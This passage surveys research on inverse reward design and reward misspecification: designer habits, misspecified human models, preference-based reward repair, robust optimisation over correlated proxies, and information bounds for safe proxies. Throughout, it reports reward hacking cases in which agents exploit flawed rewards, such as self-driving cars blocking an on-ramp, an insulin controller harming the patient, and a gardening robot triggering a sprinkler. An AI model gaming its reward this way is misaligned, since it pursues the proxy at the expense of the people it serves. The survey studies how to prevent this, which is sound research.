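Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found otherwise. The measure of success for a task is often too sparse to learn from, such as 1 for finishing and 0 for everything else. Experts therefore replace it with a reward that gives more frequent signals, which they usually find by trial and error. In a controlled study that imitated this process, experts tended to score each action in each state by how good it seemed on its own. But a reinforcement learning agent maximises the total reward over a whole run, so scores that each look sensible can together describe the wrong task.

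For example, Alice might think that a step along the path is good and a step on the lawn is bad, and give them rewards of +1 and −2. Walking to the target along the path then earns 6, but pacing up and down the path for 20 steps earns 20, so Rob never reaches the target unless something else makes him hurry.

Alice would probably notice this and revise the reward. Trial and error therefore partly helps inverse reward design, which only needs the final version to work in training. The mistakes that testing doesn't expose cause the damage. For example, if Rob's training runs last only six steps, pacing earns no more than walking to the target, so Alice may keep a reward that fails on longer runs.

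Booth and colleagues also found that experts overfit their rewards to the setup they were using. Inverse reward design can account for some of this if its robot model π matches the designer's own learner, as with the short-sighted robot earlier, but this requires a record of which learner the designer used.

Habits are a greater problem when the robot combines several rewards. Suppose Alice doesn't mind grass but writes −2 for it out of habit. After one such reward on the first training map, the robot assigns a 9.9% probability to her true weight being 0. If she does the same on five maps with that layout, the probability falls to about 1 in 3,900, because the robot multiplies the likelihoods and so treats one habit as five separate pieces of evidence. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as the robot combines more rewards, but a repeated mistake makes it more and more certain of something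 false.

### How much a wrong model of the person matters

Every method that infers rewards from people needs a model of how they behave, and no such model is exactly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that a small bias in behaviour can, in the worst case, cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They also proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. They checked these conclusions on control tasks with simulated and human data.

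On Alice's map, a tiny difference in behaviour can greatly change the grass weight Rob infers. Suppose Rob watches her walk many times and assumes the noisy model at β = 1. He infers a weight of about −4.5 if she crosses the lawn once in 1,000 walks, and −7.9 if she crosses once in a million, though the two rates differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. The inferred weight falls without limit as crossings become rarer. Restricting the weight to 0, −2 or −5 limits this error.

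*Human irrationality* (2021) examines the exponential formula more directly, using simulated people with several kinds of irrationality. Irrational behaviour sometimes made it easier to infer the reward and sometimes harder. But assuming that everyone followed the exponential formula harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person can see only one of two rewards and goes to it. A robot that assumes the person saw both concludes that the other reward can't be much better.

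To find out whether written rewards belong to the good case or the bad one, a researcher would need to know which proxies people write when their true reward is known. Ratner and colleagues collected such data, pairing known true rewards with people's slider settings, but used it to compare two ways of designing rewards. The same data could show whether people's errors follow the exponential formula and what value of β fits them.

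One response is to use a richer error model. For Alice, the modeller could assume a 10% chance that she always writes −2 for grass and 0 for lava, whatever she wants. After five identical rewards, the posterior probability of each of the three grass weights is then almost exactly one third, because five identical entries are far more likely to come from a habit than from five careful choices. The original likelihood cannot produce this result, because it depends only on the resulting routes. The modeller still has to think of the right habit in advance.

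Another approach is to ask the designer questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* has her choose between a few proxy rewards, or set a few weights while the rest stay fixed. In its experiments, small random questions outperformed the original method after as few as five answers. But the designer was simulated and answered according to the exponential formula, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when designers have habits that the formula doesn't capture.

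### Repairing the reward with preferences

Inverse reward design also depends on the written reward working well in training. That condition fails in the four test problems used in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025). In the first, self-driving cars that maximise average speed block a motorway on-ramp so other vehicles can't merge. In the second, an insulin controller saves money at the expense of the patient's health. In the third, a lockdown planner whose reward omits political costs keeps heavy restrictions in place when infections are low. In the fourth, a gardening robot visits a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered when they aren't. Inverse reward design would treat each of these rewards as evidence that the designer wanted the resulting behaviour.

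Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the written reward and adds a correction:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state, and g a neural network that starts at zero. In each round, the method trains an agent on the corrected reward and pairs its runs with runs of a reference policy, such as an imitation of human drivers. A person picks the run she prefers in each pair, and the method refits g to all the choices so far.

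A preference between two runs doesn't determine which run's value the correction g should change. On the lava map, the route through lava totals −3 under Alice's proxy and the detour −5. If she prefers the detour, g could change the ranking by more than 2 points in either of two ways, lowering the lava route's value or raising the detour's. The method therefore adds two penalties when it fits g. One keeps g near zero on pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly. The other keeps g near zero on the preferred run when the written reward ranks a pair wrongly. Together they put the correction on the lava. This suits rewards that overvalue something, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say most known cases of reward hacking involve such rewards. Both penalties shrink over the rounds so that the method can also learn other corrections.

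The experiments used simulated preferences and three random seeds per problem. After two rounds, the method had earned substantially more true reward than every alternative, including learning a reward from preferences alone, in three of the four problems. In the fourth, traffic control, it had matched the best alternative. With more preferences, it matched or beat every alternative in all four problems. In the insulin problem, however, training longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse.

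Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the agent does at least as well as the reference policy whenever a new round leaves its behaviour unchanged. The conditions include noise-free preferences that reflect how far each run falls short of optimal behaviour, which are hard for a person to give.

The repair method can help Alice only if Rob drives through lava in simulation and she compares that run with another. Inverse reward design is meant for cases where the simulations contained no lava. The repair method also returns a single reward with no measure of uncertainty, so a robot that later meets something new has no signal that it should be careful.

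### Planning for every correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, do not ask the designer for more information. They assume that the true reward has correlation r with the written one over the situations a reference policy visits, and look for the policy that does best in the worst case over all rewards with that correlation.

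After rescaling the written reward so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy, they show that this amounts to maximising

r E[R] − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − E[R]²)

E[R] is the average rescaled reward that π earns, and χ² measures how much the situations π visits differ from those the reference policy visits. The first term increases with the written reward, scaled by r. The second penalizes departures from the reference policy that the written reward doesn't account for. If the true reward has the assumed correlation and π visits only situations that the reference policy visits, the result is a lower bound on π's true improvement over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the true reward.

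The correlation puts no limit on the true reward in places the reference policy never visits, so the worst case there is arbitrarily bad. If the reference policy never enters lava, Rob stays out too. He also leaves any pot of gold alone, as he does under worst-case planning in inverse reward design.

In practice, a neural network has to estimate how much more often the agent visits each situation than the reference policy does. Liu and colleagues found that an earlier method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation, trained this network too little, and its agents still entered situations the reference policy never visited. More training reduced the problem. In the lockdown and insulin problems, the network detected no such situations for any policy, but the researchers say it may have missed them.

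They tested the approach on the same four problems and on a language model, where a reward model with 70 million parameters served as the proxy reward and one with 8 billion served as the true reward. Their policies had better worst-case rewards than those from the earlier method and remained competitive on the true reward. A version that assumes the reward is linear in known features did best when the list of features was right, but lost its advantage when the true reward depended on features missing from the list.

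Choosing r is difficult, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to do it. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. The modeller still has to choose a number that is hard to know, r instead of β, but no longer needs a theory of how designers make mistakes.

| Method | Needs, besides the written reward | Returns | Relies on |
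|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | Training environment, possible proxies, prior, β | A distribution over true rewards | The written reward working well in training |
| Preference-Based Reward Repair | Reference policy, simulator, a person's preferences | One corrected reward and a policy trained on it | A person seeing the bad behaviour in a comparison |
| Robust optimisation | Reference policy, simulator, r | A cautious policy and the reward that is worst for it | The assumed correlation being right |

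### How much information a safe reward needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) are more pessimistic about written rewards in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, the proxy depends on the true reward but, given the true reward, is independent of the environment where the agent ends up. Alice, for example, writes her reward without knowing about the lava. The agent in the model then learns everything about its environment and maximises the proxy literally.

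They call the result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V†. The threshold can be no higher than the value of the best policy chosen in ignorance of both the environment and the true reward. Their example of such a policy is an untrained robot, which falls over and does little harm. To stay above the threshold, they prove, the proxy must carry at least

(1/p) × D

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D compares the threshold with what an agent achieves by maximising an unrelated reward. Formally, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, between a coin that lands heads with probability V† and one that lands heads with probability V̄ + σ̄/2. V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of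 the true reward that the agent gets by maximising the best unrelated reward.

The factor 1/p arises because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the proxy has to identify enough of them for at least one to be reachable. For example, if V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If each outcome is reachable with probability at most one in a million, the proxy must convey at least 2.3 million bits, whereas Alice's choice among nine proxies conveys at most 3.2. For a realistic coding agent, Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be far larger, perhaps terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes.

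Bayesian inference doesn't add information about the true reward beyond what Alice wrote. A robot that plans for the average reward under its posterior is maximising a fixed reward computed from her proxy. The cell-by-cell rule in Lavaland also maximises a fixed reward, using the lowest sampled reward in each cell. If the theorem's conditions hold, the same bound applies to inverse reward design with either planner.

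The condition most open to dispute is that the reward for one outcome carries no information about the reward for any other. A second theorem relaxes this by letting outcomes within a group share a value, but the groups remain independent. A linear reward breaks the condition, because learning the weight for grass determines the value of grass on every route. Inverse reward design can therefore avoid the bound if what people want depends on only a few features. Marklund and colleagues, however, assume that human preferences are too complex to write down.

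They suggest two remedies. One is to limit the agent's capabilities. They prove that for any budget of bits, some proxy beats the ignorant policy if the agent optimises it weakly enough. The proof assumes that the best ignorant policies sometimes differ in true value. The other remedy is to keep learning what the designer wants after deployment, including by asking her.

### Larger problems

Published work has applied inverse reward design's likelihood to small problems, from the robot arm, with four weights, to Lavaland, with 50 numbers per cell. A search of preprints from 2024 onwards found no paper applying it to neural-network rewards or language models.

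Some work on language models comes close to inverse reward design. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) presents a Bayesian framework for checking and refining the objectives of language models, and cites the 2017 paper on inverse reward design. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) trains language models on hand-designed rewards, starting with the length of the answer and adding features. A reward counts as a success if a separate "ground truth" reward keeps rising along with it during training. This is closer to the search by Singh and colleagues for rewards that work than to inferring what a designer meant.

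The main obstacle for language models is the normalising constant, because each planning call means another reinforcement learning run. At one day per run, 100 sampled proxies would take 100 days of computing, and the 10,102 calls counted earlier for Sample-Z would take nearly 28 years.

MaxEnt-Z avoids those runs, but its sum over trajectories is manageable only where many routes pass through the same cell. In text, every different beginning is a new state, so routes never merge. Language models write in tokens, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token answers. A modeller would have to estimate the sum from samples, with the same risk of missing good answers.

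When the reward is a neural network, it is also unclear what else the designer could have written. Nearly all networks with random weights would produce nonsense, so a sample of them would contain no serious alternative to the one she chose. Usually nobody chose the weights, because the network learned them from people's comparisons between answers. Those comparisons are the evidence about what people want, and a modeller can apply Jeon and colleagues' formula to them directly.

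The most promising case is probably a reward that adds up a few scores with weights that a person sets by hand, such as one score for helpfulness and penalties for length and for needless refusals. The designer of such a reward chooses from a manageable set of proxies, and a hundred training runs on a small model may be affordable. The modeller would then have to show that the small model responds to changes in the weights as the large one does.
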